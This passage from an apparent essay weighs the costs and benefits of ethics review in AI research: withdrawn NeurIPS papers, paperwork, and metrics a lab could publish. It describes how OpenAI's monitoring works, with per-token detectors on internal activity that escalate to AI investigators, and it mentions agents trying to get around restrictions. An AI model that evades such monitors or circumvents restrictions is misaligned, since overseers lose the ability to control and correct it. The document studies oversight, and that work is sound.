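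Some researchers abandon a study before it reaches a committee because they expect trouble. These studies are nearly invisible because nobody files an application for them. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of papers flagged for ethics review, compared with 20% of all submissions. Ethics review may have scared some of them off, but reviewers also tended to flag papers they already disliked, and authors often withdraw a paper after bad technical reviews. One author whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed had completely cut a disputed part of a paper. Depending on what that part contained, the cut either protected the public from a hazard or deprived it of a useful finding.

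Rules that apply to all research can delay safety research too. OpenAI gave safety work priority in its August move to more secure systems, but that work still had to wait, and Anthropic's pause held up its outside cybersecurity evaluations. Both decisions were reasonable, but a pause that delays testing is safest if the company also stops expanding the use of the model it planned to test.

### The price of monitoring

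The largest published cost in this area is for a safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. (*Inference* means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning.) A company that spends $10 million on running models under this system would therefore spend about another $2 million on monitoring them. The 20% figure is an average, and OpenAI says the share varies a lot between workloads.

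The system is expensive because it runs continuously. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI also says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These costs are separate from the cost of a committee, since a company could have monitoring without reviewers or reviewers without monitoring. The cheaper screen in the earlier example would cost only $117,000 a year in reviewers' time, so a committee's salaries are likely to be a small expense for a frontier company. The safeguards and delays a committee imposes can cost far more, so it should have to explain what each one is for.

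### Paperwork and false assurance

Many critics of prior review think it teaches people to fill in forms. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019), Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue that for some researchers ethics has become a "tick box" exercise to get past the committee. A British experiment described by Prunkl and colleagues shows how this can happen. A funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed work, including risks to society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. They later said they had felt out of their depth.

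A form like that can be worse than having no form if people trust it. Managers may relax their own checks because a project has "passed ethics", and the public may assume that someone competent looked for the worst outcome. The team running a dangerous test could treat approval as permission to ignore an alarm.

Defenders reply that thinking about harm is a skill that researchers learn partly by being required to practise it. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) calls impact statements a positive step because they acknowledge that people who build AI have a responsibility to society. In the nanoscience experiment, the applicants who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other fields into their projects, which suggests that the others lacked help rather than goodwill. A researcher who knows that a panel will ask about misuse may also drop the worst idea before applying, though the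 panel will get no credit for preventing it.

The critics are mostly right about forms that nobody reads closely, and the NeurIPS statements are good evidence of this. Their argument is weaker against a review like Stanford's, where experts respond to the researchers and funding is held until the review is done. Even there, the defenders have shown only that review changes projects, not that it makes them safer. Dawson and colleagues would keep prior review and add another review after the research is finished, when a committee can compare what happened with what the researchers promised. That would also help with false assurance, because reviewers would find out which of their approvals had been mistakes.

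### What a laboratory could publish

No laboratory can publish the number of catastrophes it prevented, but it can publish figures that would reveal a review process that does nothing, or one that obstructs everybody:

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | Reviews in each tier, as a share of all projects started | Teams can split projects or leave them off the list |
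| Projects changed | Changes to a model's access, tasks, data or release, with changes of wording counted separately | Teams can drop a change after approval |
| Projects stopped | Refusals, withdrawals after review, and runs halted midway | A low number can mean weak reviewers or sensible applicants |
| Time to decision | The median and the slowest tenth, for each tier | Staff can start the clock late |
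| Hazards missed | Incidents and blocked attempts that the reviewers hadn't foreseen, including in exempt projects | A laboratory that looks harder will find more |

An average alone would hide the worst delays. If nine decisions take two days each and the tenth takes 92, the average is 11 days and the median is two, so neither figure shows that one team waited 92 days.

Missed hazards are the most informative measure and the hardest to count. The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake would work here. Two reviewers separately list the hazards of the same project before they talk. Suppose one finds eight, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards, so it's reasonable to guess that the second reviewer's six are about half of the total, which would be 12. Together the reviewers found ten, so they probably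 missed about two.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to spot. Very obscure hazards escape both reviewers, so the true number is usually higher. The method also counts false alarms as hazards. For the two NeurIPS committees, it would estimate that about 169 of the 882 papers deserved a flag, which is surely too many given how often the specialists found no problem. The method is most useful for tracking one laboratory over time, when the kinds of project and the definition of a hazard stay the same.

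A laboratory could also compare the ethical issues its researchers list with those its reviewers list. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's research program declared the ethical issues in their own proposals. When a proposal went on to a full screening, at least two outside experts also looked for issues. If a laboratory's reviewers rarely add to the researchers' list, they may be wasting their time, or the researchers may have become very good at identifying issues themselves. The laboratory could find out which by planting a few applications, like the invented projects for testing a screen.

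A laboratory could test the effect of stricter review by randomly assigning half of the projects near the border between two tiers to the stricter one, then counting how often agents in each group tried to get around a restriction. No dangerous project would have to go unreviewed, and with a few hundred projects in each group, the laboratory might learn whether the extra review helped.
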